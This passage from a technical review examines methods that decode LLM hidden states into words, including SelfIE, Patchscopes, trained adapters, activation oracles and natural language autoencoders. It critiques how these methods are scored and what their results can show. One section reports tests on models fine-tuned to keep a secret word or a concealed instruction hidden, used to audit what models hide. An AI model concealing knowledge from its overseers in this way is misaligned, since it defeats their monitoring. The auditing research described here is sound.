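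$$\mathrm{relevancy}(t_j) = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h_i^{\ell}) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

In a made-up example, the first word, "Mount", has a probability of 0.40 with the hidden state and 0.05 without it, so its score is the difference, 0.35. The later word "attraction" follows "is a popular tourist", and its probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88. Its score is only 0.02 because the earlier words already make it likely without the hidden state.

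A low score doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the concept. After "Mount", the word "Everest" might have a probability of 0.70 even without the hidden state. Its score then can't exceed 0.30, however clearly the hidden state identifies the mountain. The score also covers only the words in the description, so it can't show whether the hidden state contains concepts that the description omits.

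A high score shows that a word became more likely when this vector replaced the placeholder. Many other vectors might have the same effect for a generic word such as "person". Inserting a hidden state from unrelated text and comparing the two probabilities would test for this. The score also doesn't separate what the hidden state contained from what the reader added. If the hidden state only identifies Mount Everest and the reader's later layers supply "Nepal", then "Nepal" still gets a high score, because the model would not have written it without the insertion. Like any result from a second prompt, the score can't show that the model used the concept in the original run.

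The choice of baseline matters as well. The relevancy score compares the hidden state with a meaningless placeholder, so it also gives credit for information that the word carries in any context. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, compare the hidden state with the word itself. In their example, a model reads about purple broccoli, and the researcher asks which color the hidden state at "broccoli" carries. They ask the question once with the hidden state inserted and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" in its place, then combine the two sets of logits:

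$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{inserted}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{word}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the hidden state gives "green" a logit of 3.0 and "purple" 2.5, while the ordinary word gives them 4.0 and 1.0. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected values are 2.0 for "green" and 4.0 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple", the color in the text. For finding the sense of "black" in a particular sentence, the word "black" on its own would likewise be a better baseline than a placeholder. The correction can exaggerate a small difference, so a corrected answer should not count as a measure of how strongly the hidden state favors one reading.

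### The TextWorld test

To test SelfIE against known answers, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each sample pairs a passage about rooms, objects and actions with the name of one object, a state that object is in at the end of the passage, and a state it is not in. One passage describes a bedroom with a closed wooden door to the east, and the question is whether the door is closed or open. They generated 12,900 samples, kept 3,400 for evaluation and used the other 9,500 to train linear probes for comparison.

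The subject model reads the passage, followed by the object's name. Chen and colleagues take the hidden state at that final mention of the name and insert it into a prompt that names the object and asks the reader to choose only between the object's two states, listed in random order. The reader does not see the passage. An answer counts as correct if it contains the object's true state.

SelfIE recovered 60 to 80 percent of the states and did better on hidden states from later layers. This was about as good as a probe trained on 100 labeled samples. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so the lowest results, from the earlier layers, are only modestly better than chance.

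Chen and colleagues balanced the data so that a probe given only the object's name, or only the passage, did no better than chance. The information about the object's state therefore probably came from the hidden state, rather than from a guess that doors are usually closed. But the model may not have worked out the state of the room. The bedroom passage says that the door is closed, so attention could simply have carried the word "closed" to the object's position.

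The test is also a choice between two options, which is much easier than the open-ended summary that makes SelfIE attractive. A reader that can choose correctly between "open" and "closed" might still summarize the same hidden state unreliably. The result is more relevant to studies that offer a fixed choice, as Sun and colleagues did with "race" and "color".

Smaller models did worse, largely because they didn't follow the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that 27.17 percent of answers from the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat named neither option, compared with 17.68 percent for 13B and 3.84 percent for 70B. When they excluded these answers, the three models had similar accuracy. This suggests that the smaller models' hidden states were not much less informative, although the excluded samples may have been harder, in which case the comparison overstates the smaller models' accuracy. These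 failures are easy to detect in a two-way choice, but when the prompt asks for a summary, a model that ignores the hidden state can still write something that looks like a valid answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a SelfIE description predicts how a hidden state affects behavior. They told LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to treat humans as more important than aliens, and it prioritized humans in all 100 test scenarios involving both. They then used a single example to adjust the weights of layer 6 so that the layer would produce a hidden state whose description expressed equality. The adjusted model weighed humans and aliens equally in 96 percent of the scenarios, compared with 1 percent when the same procedure used a randomly chosen hidden state and target. This is good evidence that the description matched the hidden state's effect on the model, though for only one concept. Results were weaker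 when they used SelfIE to edit 844 facts. The model gave the new answer to 58 percent of the original prompts and 36 percent of paraphrases.

### Patchscopes as a set of choices

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general operation that includes the insertion step of SelfIE. The researcher takes a hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ from the subject model and makes five choices about the second run: the target prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ in that prompt, a mapping $f$ to apply to the hidden state, the model $M^*$ that acts as reader, and the insertion layer $\ell^*$. The operation is then

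$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

SelfIE calls the target prompt the interpretation prompt. The mapping $f$ is often the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. If the target prompt runs on a different model, that model's hidden states may have a different number of dimensions or use different coordinates, and $f$ has to translate between them.

The logit lens is the case where the reader is the subject model, the mapping is the identity and the insertion layer is the last one. No layers remain after the insertion, so the target prompt has no effect. The tuned lens differs only in that its mapping is learned. The Jacobian lens, which came two years later, also fits, with $J_\ell$ as the mapping.

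| Method | Target prompt | Mapping | Insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No effect | Identity | Last |
| Tuned lens | No effect | Learned matrix and constant | Last |
| Jacobian lens | No effect | Average Jacobian | Last |
| SelfIE | Request to summarize a message | Identity | Early (3 of 80) |
| Token identity | Random tokens, each repeated | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Attribute extraction | Phrase such as "The largest city in x" | Identity | Every layer in turn |

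SelfIE fits the Patchscopes scheme if the hidden state can be inserted at several positions, since SelfIE fills five placeholders at once. The scheme also covers activation patching. In the Louvre example, the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the hidden state is inserted at the layer it came from. The two uses differ mainly in what the researcher learns from the output. In activation patching, the target prompt is the task under study, and a change in the answer shows that the hidden state affects it. In a Patchscope for reading, the target prompt is a question about the hidden state, and the researcher wants the answer itself.

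The question can take many forms. The baseline version of SelfIE in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats the hidden state as an unknown word and asks for its meaning. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions that need several steps of reasoning, uses a prompt that Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed to get descriptions of people, places and companies. The prompt lists three examples, such as Syria with a short description, and ends with a placeholder for the hidden state, so that the model continues the pattern. The study repeats each insertion three times and combines the results. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, warn that the wording can strongly affect the result, so comparisons between layers or models should use the same prompt.

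### Recovering the next token

The lenses recover the model's final prediction from a middle layer with varying success. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a Patchscope could do better. Their prompt consists of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ends with one more token. They take a hidden state from the original run, insert it at that last position in the same layer, and let the remaining layers run. This method, which they call the token identity Patchscope, needs no training.

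"Patchscopes" compared a Patchscope with the logit lens and a tuned lens on 2,000 text samples and four models (LLaMA-2 13B, Vicuna 13B, Pythia 12B and GPT-J 6B). The main measure was how often each method's top token matched the model's own. From layer 10 upward, the Patchscope did best on all four models, with gains of up to 98 percent over the other methods in layers 18 to 22. In the first 10 layers, every method did poorly. The Patchscope and the logit lens were about equal, and the tuned lens was slightly better than both.

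Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's output probabilities. For this comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it by linear regression to match the last hidden state instead. Output probabilities are closer to what the comparison measures, so the Patchscope's advantage might be smaller against the original version.

The Patchscope also uses more computation than a lens. A lens skips the layers between the source layer and the output, while the Patchscope runs them on the hidden state with a different text around it. If the top token still matches the model's prediction, the hidden state contained enough information for the remaining layers to reach that prediction without the original context. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that hidden states often carry this information quite early. However, the test can't distinguish a hidden state that already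 contained the answer from one that held an unfinished intermediate result, which the remaining layers then completed.

The examples of repetition in the surrounding prompt apparently help the model produce the token that the hidden state favors. On LLaMA-2 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues got similar results with five different random sets of tokens, but generally worse results when they replaced the repeated tokens with padding.

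Predicting the next token well is only indirect evidence that a Patchscope can find what a word means to the model, because the Patchscope may, like the tuned lens, hide the steps that lead to the prediction. The lack of an advantage below layer 10 also matters, because layer 10 is already a quarter of the way through LLaMA-2 13B and more than a third of the way through GPT-J.

### Extracting attributes

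A different target prompt can elicit a particular fact about whatever the hidden state represents. For a sentence that mentions the United States, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the hidden state at "States", insert it at the "x" in "The largest city in x", and check whether "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens. They ran this test on GPT-J with 12 kinds of facts and 1,453 data points. The source sentences came from Wikipedia text that mentions the subject, but they weren't necessarily about the fact being tested.

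For comparison, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer from the same hidden states. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on 6 of the 12 tasks, and the probe on 1. On the other 5, the differences were not significant. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over source layers:

| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Substance phase | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Fruit outside color | 35.5% | 71.0% |
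| Object superclass | 65.6% | 54.8% |
| Position in a sport | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Food from country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Company CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |

The largest gains come from tasks that a probe can hardly do. A probe chooses among the answers in its training data, and almost every company has a different CEO, so if a company is missing from the training data, its CEO probably is too. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 data points. On capital cities, the probe scored 0 percent and the Patchscope 61.6 percent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left this task out of the main comparison because the probe failed completely. These results show the value of an open vocabulary more than what the hidden states contain. Tasks in which many items share a few answers, such as whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas, allow a fairer comparison. The Patchscope did better on that task, but the probe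 was better at naming the general category of an object.

The scoring also favored the Patchscope because it counted an answer as correct if any insertion layer produced it. Li and colleagues report much lower scores when only one layer counts.

The Patchscope's advantage over the probe was most consistent at early source layers. It did as well as the probe or better in the middle layers, and did worse almost only in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later hidden states shift toward predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder for the reader to extract. They don't claim that early hidden states explicitly contain those attributes.

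This restraint follows from a caveat in the Patchscopes paper that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that all of it was in the hidden state. The hidden state is, however, the only information from the original text that reaches the reader. A Patchscope therefore shows what the reader's later layers can produce from one hidden state. When the subject model is itself the reader, this is evidence that a concept is available to the model, in the sense used earlier.

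The caveat matters a great deal for attribute extraction, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could already complete from an ordinary prompt. The reader could therefore already name the largest city in the United States, and the hidden state only had to identify the country. The same problem arises with a word that has two meanings. If the reader receives the hidden state at "black" and outputs "race", the hidden state may have identified only the word, and the reader may have supplied the meaning from its training. As with the tuned lens, comparing two sentences is safer than relying on a single reading, because the reader's training is the same for both.

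Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a Patchscope to correct errors in two-step questions, such as one about the CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They selected 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could do each step separately. Normally it answered 19.57 percent of these correctly. They then took the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the company and inserted it where the rest of the question needs a company name. Accuracy rose to 50 percent. The hidden state evidently contained enough information about the company for the model's layers to use, even when the model had failed to do so in the normal run. But the researchers had to know where each question divides into steps, and they counted a question as correct if any combination of source and insertion layer produced the right answer.

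### Choosing the insertion layer

Chen and colleagues repeated the TextWorld test with different insertion layers and found that accuracy was generally higher below layer 20, in the first quarter of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's 80 layers. This is probably because the reader generates its answer at positions after the placeholders, and only attention can carry information to those positions. An insertion at layer 3 leaves 77 layers to move the information and turn it into an answer, compared with 10 for an insertion at layer 70.

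A second disadvantage of late insertion is that later positions can attend to the placeholder's own hidden states in the layers below the insertion. Insertion at layer 30 leaves thirty layers in which they can do so, compared with three for insertion at layer 3. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the resulting errors placeholder contamination. When they inserted hidden states for "Paris Hilton" into Vicuna 13B at the layers they came from, the descriptions moved from pasta to hotels to the celebrity over the first six layers. From layer 7 onward, the model described "x" as a placeholder for a variable or concept. A researcher who took those descriptions at face value might conclude that the model no longer represented Paris Hilton.

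This problem affects descriptions more than single-token readings. Methods such as the token identity Patchscope read only the next-token prediction at the insertion position, so they generate no later tokens that could attend to the placeholder. Inserting at layer 0, as Pepper and colleagues do, avoids the problem for longer descriptions too, because the hidden state replaces the placeholder's input embedding entirely.

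Other experiments also favor early insertion. In attribute extraction on GPT-J, success was highest when both the source and insertion layers were in the early to middle part of the model. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a larger model to read the hidden states of a smaller one from the same family, with a learned mapping between them, inserting at early layers of the larger model worked best. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) combines hidden states to shorten prompts, and its best setting for Llama 3.1 8B took them from layer 12 and inserted the result at layer 2. That method trains a small network to combine the hidden states, so the exact layers may not carry over to SelfIE.

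Early insertion also has drawbacks. It can place a hidden state far from its source layer, and the layers that follow may not process it correctly. Inserting at the source layer avoids this mismatch, but if that layer is late, placeholder contamination returns and few layers remain for generating an answer. Early insertion also gives the interpreting model more layers in which to add information that wasn't in the hidden state. At the opposite extreme, the logit lens uses no further layers, which prevents such additions but also leaves no computation for explaining what the hidden state means.

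Gong, Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer without trying every combination. They use the same layer for source and insertion and score it on two criteria. The first is whether the logit lens already ranks the attribute in the text, such as purple, above the usual one. This tends to exclude layers where the attribute has not yet appeared. The second is whether the reader's answer is sensitive to changes in the hidden state along a direction that a probe has learned for the attribute. This is meant to exclude layers where the model's answer is already fixed. They give the first criterion a weight of 0.8 because that worked best in their experiments. The method needs labeled examples and a probe, so it is less convenient than a reader that requires no training.

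Without such a rule, a researcher could try 1,024 combinations of source and insertion layer in Llama 3 8B for every hidden state. With that many attempts, the word "race" may well appear in some output by chance. It is safer to choose the layers using sentences whose meaning is clear, then use the same layers for the ambiguous ones.

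## Readers trained to interpret hidden states

SelfIE inserts a hidden state into a model that was not trained to interpret one, and small changes in the length of the inserted vector can ruin the model's description. Training the model that reads the vector, or a small function that transforms the vector first, reduces this problem. But a trained reader also learns what descriptions usually look like, so it can be hard to tell whether an answer comes from the hidden state or from those learned patterns.

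### The scale of the inserted vector

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied SelfIE to the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a hidden state down into a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognizable topic, and a language model usually labels each one from texts in which it is active. The researchers asked the model "What does X mean?" and replaced the hidden state at "X" with the direction multiplied by a scale, which they had to choose because a direction has no natural length.

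Pepper and colleagues found that the best scale differs from vector to vector and that most vectors work only within a narrow range. A researcher can't tell from the wording of a description that the scale was wrong. In one example, a Llama 3 feature is active on code for handling events. The untrained reader described it as a small hill at scale 1, a device that detects an event at scale 2 and a formal meeting at scale 3. After training, the descriptions mentioned event handling at all three scales. Pepper and colleagues admit that they picked a striking example.

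### A learned scale and a learned constant

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small function that transforms the vector before insertion:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a constant vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 trainable numbers. The researchers first rescale every vector to length 1, so the adapter receives only its direction. The adapter's output replaces the placeholder's input embedding in a prompt that asks for the placeholder's meaning. Using vectors with known labels, the researchers train $\alpha$ and $b$ to make the words of each label more probable.

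Each training pair is either an SAE feature with its label or a topic vector with a description of the topic. To make the topic vectors, Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the hidden state at the end of the prompt after layer 19, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several descriptions of each topic.

For topics left out of training, a description counted as correct if it was closer in meaning to the right topic than to any other. The simple adapter succeeded on 79.4 percent of topics, compared with 1.3 percent for untrained SelfIE. An adapter with a full matrix in place of $\alpha$ reached 93.7 percent. These figures count the best of six descriptions at different scales, and a researcher who doesn't know the topic can't tell which is best. At a single fixed scale, the full-matrix adapter still scored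 82.9 percent and untrained SelfIE 0.04 percent. The simple adapter works much less well on some models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it identified only 8.3 percent of topics, while the full-matrix adapter identified 52.6 percent.

Generation scoring tests a description of an SAE feature by having the model write short texts that fit the description and measuring the share of them that activate the feature. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best adapter scored 69.7 percent, while the labels it was trained on scored 50.0 percent. A reader can outperform its training labels if their errors are mostly random, because training on thousands of labels averages the errors out. However, the adapter had six different descriptions to choose from, while the baseline had six copies of one label. A fairer baseline, which added five paraphrases to the original label, scored 60.4 percent. On Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter only matched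 the paraphrased labels, scoring 38.9 percent against their 39.1.

The full matrix did well on topics, but it has about 17 million entries, enough to memorize a training set. When Pepper and colleagues trained it on topics and tested it on SAE features, it scored 22.1 percent. On the same test, untrained SelfIE scored 30.1 percent and the simple adapter scored 39.3 percent.

### What the constant contributes

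Most of the improvement in training comes from $b$, which is the same for every hidden state. Pepper and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower when the reader gives the correct label a higher probability, on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Adapter | Loss on new features |
|---|---|
| None | 4.83 |
| $\alpha$ only | 4.54 |
| $\alpha$ and $b$ | 1.79 |
| Best (adds a small matrix) | 1.62 |

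Adding $b$ lowers the loss by about 2.75, or roughly 85 percent of the total gain. Similarly, the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came almost entirely from its constant.

The adapter's success on topics depends on the hidden states. With $b$ alone, the reader would receive the same input every time and would give each of the roughly 50,000 topics the same description. The constant's 85 percent share is based on the loss, which counts every word of the label. A reader can predict many of those words by learning the usual length, phrasing and subject matter of labels, and a constant can teach all of that. The share therefore doesn't measure how much of a description's information comes from the constant. The 85 percent may also include some of the hidden states' contribution, since $b$ might enable the reader to use $\alpha h$.

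Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals, then varied the scale of the inserted vector. Every description was in capitals at a scale of 0.5, where $b$ dominates, but only 1.4 percent were at 5.5. Generation scores were highest in between, at 43 percent for a scale of 2.1. The format thus came from $b$ and the subject mostly from the vector, and the scale determined how much each contributed.

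They also inserted a vector of zeros, so the reader received only $b$. The topic adapter for Llama 3.1 8B answered "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and an adapter for a Qwen model described the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. A hidden state with little usable content might produce an equally specific answer. With the tuned lens, comparing two hidden states nearly cancels the constant, but here $\alpha h + b$ passes through the whole model, so $b$ can affect the answers for the two states differently. Before accepting "a racial group" as a reading of "black", it would be sensible to check what the same adapter returns for zeros and for unrelated words.

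Ordinary hidden states usually carry several things at once, unlike SAE features or topic vectors. Pepper and colleagues therefore tested the topic adapter on hidden states from two-step questions. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", a model may first identify Plato, whom neither the question nor the answer names. They generated ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and 20 positions, or 6,400 per question. At least one description named the unstated intermediate for 91.0 percent of 500 questions, compared with 56.4 percent for the untrained reader. With so many attempts, some descriptions could contain the right name by chance, and single descriptions were much less reliable. On questions where both methods succeeded at least once, 4.26 percent of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38 percent of the untrained reader's contained the name.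 Many of the rest came from layers or positions where the model may not have identified the person yet.

### LatentQA and activation oracles

An adapter of this kind only answers the question of what a vector means. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training the reader itself to answer many different questions about hidden states, a task they named LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the LatentQA training data as invented conversations. In each one, a system prompt (the instruction that precedes the user's message) tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The reader receives hidden states from part of the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and training adjusts its weights until it gives the right answer.

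Karvonen and colleagues extended this to a wider range of tasks and called the resulting readers activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt gives the number of the source layer, then one placeholder for each hidden state, then a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each hidden state to the placeholder's own:

$$\bar{h}_s \leftarrow \bar{h}_s + \lVert \bar{h}_s \rVert \, \frac{h_i^{\ell}}{\lVert h_i^{\ell} \rVert}$$

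The double bars denote length. If the placeholder's hidden state has length 5 and the inserted one has length 200, the inserted one is scaled to length 5 and keeps its direction. This sets the scale without a search but discards any information in the original length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's hidden state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, the lengths of the hidden states there grew 100,000-fold during training.

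The oracle's training set has about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 are questions about system prompts and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement true. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens whose hidden states it received. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text. They also appear to help with other tasks. Of two training sets of equal size, the one with word prediction gave better results on most tests.

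The most demanding tests used subject models that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden knowledge. In one, a model learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, although it had never received hidden states from a fine-tuned model and the word did not appear in the text. The best earlier method that uses a model's internals did so in 4 percent. On a test with a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method of that type scored 52 percent. The oracle matched or beat the best method based on prompting alone in two of the three hidden-knowledge tests, but questioning the subject model worked better in the third.

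Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The oracle received only the hidden states for a person's name. On open models, it answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, versus about 5 percent for an untrained reader, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's hidden states and the original model's on the same prompt. An oracle could help identify that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, even when the prompt was an unrelated one about a joke. The same method could be used to compare a base model with its aligned version.

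These tests are good evidence that an oracle can extract information that isn't in the input text. Testing whether it usually does so requires comparing it with a reader that receives only the text. Because the oracle is trained, its answers are weaker evidence than SelfIE's that a concept is available to the subject model.

### Which layers trained readers cover

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles for open models on hidden states from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the subject model's depth. These are layers 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3 8B, and layers 20, 40 and 60 in the 70B model. The 25 percent layer counts as early under this report's definition, but the training data included no hidden states from earlier layers.

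The oracles answered classification questions about equally well at all three training depths and at 33 and 66 percent, which were not in the training data. They did much worse at 0 and 10 percent. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that early layers contain less of the relevant information, and that hidden states from those layers are also unlike anything the oracles saw in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing an oracle trained on layers 1 to 7 would help, and until someone does, the existing oracles' failure at layer 3 shouldn't count as evidence that a concept is absent there.

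The best depth for finding secret words varies between models. Karvonen and colleagues got better results at 50 percent depth than at 75 percent. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that 25 percent worked best for Gemma 2 9B and 75 percent for two larger models. On one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41 percent three quarters of the way through the model and 6 percent halfway through. A study that reads a single layer could miss a concept that is easy to find at another.

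Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B without giving it the layer numbers. In a simplified version of generation scoring, it scored 65.7 percent, slightly above the 64.7 percent of separate adapters for each layer and well above the 41.0 percent of untrained SelfIE. They say this may be because directions keep much the same meaning from layer to layer, or because $b$ is simply a good general instruction to describe a vector. The figures are averages over all layers and concern SAE features, so they don't show that the adapter can read an ordinary hidden state at layer 3.

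### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Oracles make frequent mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues report that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested oracles on safety tasks in 2026 and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. They used the secret-word test because every answer is plainly right or wrong. With 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the subject model and three questions for the oracle, they had 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. They compared five measures of confidence:

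| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Direct scoring of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

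The ranges cover the four oracles, with sampled answers drawn at the default temperature. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If an oracle is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Separation is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, and a value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

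The confidence that an oracle writes is useless by this standard. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in 22 percent of cases. Its output probabilities still contained some information about uncertainty. When Torrielli and colleagues gave the oracles five labels from "very low" to "very high" and measured the probability of each, "very high" was nearly always the most probable, but its probability tended to be higher for correct answers.

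Scoring a list of candidates worked best because it prevents generic answers. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and instead gave "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, direct scoring found the correct word, so the oracles had more information than their free-text answers showed.

This result supports Sun and colleagues' decision to have the reader choose between "race" and "color" instead of answering an open-ended request. But a forced choice always returns one of the candidates. Even if a hidden state carries neither sense of "black", the probabilities of "race" and "color" still add up to 1, so a slight preference for one word can be mistaken for a finding. When there is no list of candidates, agreement among sampled answers is the safest measure, and Torrielli and colleagues tuned its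 sampling temperature using only five known secret words.

No confidence measure covers everything an oracle leaves out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that a fine-tuned reader can fail to report a particular concept even though it is still decodable.

### Learning by reconstruction

Adapters and oracles need examples with known answers, and for most hidden states nobody knows the correct description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by testing whether a second model can rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer $V$ that writes the description $d$ and a reconstructor $R$ that turns it back into a vector:

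$$d \sim V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(d), \qquad \text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, both from 2026, give details of the training:

1. Claude writes summaries of the text that precedes each hidden state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both models first learn from these summaries because training was unstable without them.
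2. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a placeholder and writes several descriptions of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it writes eight.
3. The reconstructor reads each description inside a fixed prompt. A learned matrix and constant convert its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the closest estimates, and the reconstructor learns to make its estimates closer still.

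The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it writes a description by choosing separate words, and the reconstruction error can't pass back through those choices as it would through ordinary layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions are poor at first and become more informative as reconstruction improves.

Still, the reward measures only whether the reconstructor can recover the vector. A description can earn a high reward by identifying the passage, without explaining what the model represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Yet linear probes classified those hidden states better than the same system did. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mainly confirmed that the cycle of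 describing and reconstructing worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The reward also favors descriptions of whatever takes up most of the vector. Suppose a hidden state at "black" is (10, 1), where the first number identifies the word and the second its sense. A description that gives only the word might lead the reconstructor to (10, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the original is 101, so the reconstruction is 99 percent accurate by this measure, even though the description leaves out whether "black" refers to race or color. A concept's absence from an NLA description is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

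*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs trained on an original model reconstruct the hidden states of lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well, so one NLA can work for more than one version of a model. This may not hold for a base model and its aligned version, because alignment training may change a model more than light fine-tuning does. Early layers would need separate work, since the baseline NLA in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reads only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers.

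## Whether a description comes from the hidden state or from the reader

Suppose a model reads the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a reader that receives its hidden states reports that the official currency is the New Zealand dollar. The hidden states may have contained the currency, or they may have contained only "New Zealand", which is in the text, and the reader may have supplied the rest from its own training. Li and colleagues, whose tests include this phrase, asked whether readers convey privileged information, meaning facts about the model that can be learned from its hidden states but not from its input text alone. They found that the usual tests can't determine this, and that readers mostly failed the tests designed to do so.

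### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues used six attribute tasks from earlier studies of readers, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation a star belongs to. They tested two readers on Llama 3.1 8B and on Ministral 8B, a model of the same size from Mistral. One was a Patchscope, which receives a single hidden state. The other was a reader trained on LatentQA, which receives the hidden states of every position after one layer. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text and the question but no hidden states. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are average accuracies, taken over source layers 1 to 15 for the two readers:

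| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscope | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to the hidden states gave no overall advantage, and the Patchscope did much worse than the text-only model. On Llama, the trained reader did significantly better on two tasks, identifying athletes' sports and playing positions. But this may be because the text-only model tends to write long answers and may not reach the right word within 20 tokens.

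This result shows a limit of the tests more than of the readers. The trained reader never saw the text, so any information it had about New Zealand came from the hidden states. But if a model can pass a test using the text alone, passing it can't show that a reader found anything beyond the text. At most, such a test can detect that the subject model has lost part of its input by a given layer.

### Reconstructing the input

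A reader could get the right answer by working out the text's content from the hidden states and then answering as the text-only model does. Li and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain enough information for this. In a procedure called inversion, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its hidden states after layer 15, then gave only the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

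With the hidden states of all positions, the reconstructions were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. Llama then answered 64 percent of the attribute questions from the reconstructions, the same as the trained reader. The text was just as recoverable at layer 7 of 32, where Li and colleagues again found an average of 64 percent. A reader that receives every position of an early layer can therefore do well without finding anything the model has computed from the text.

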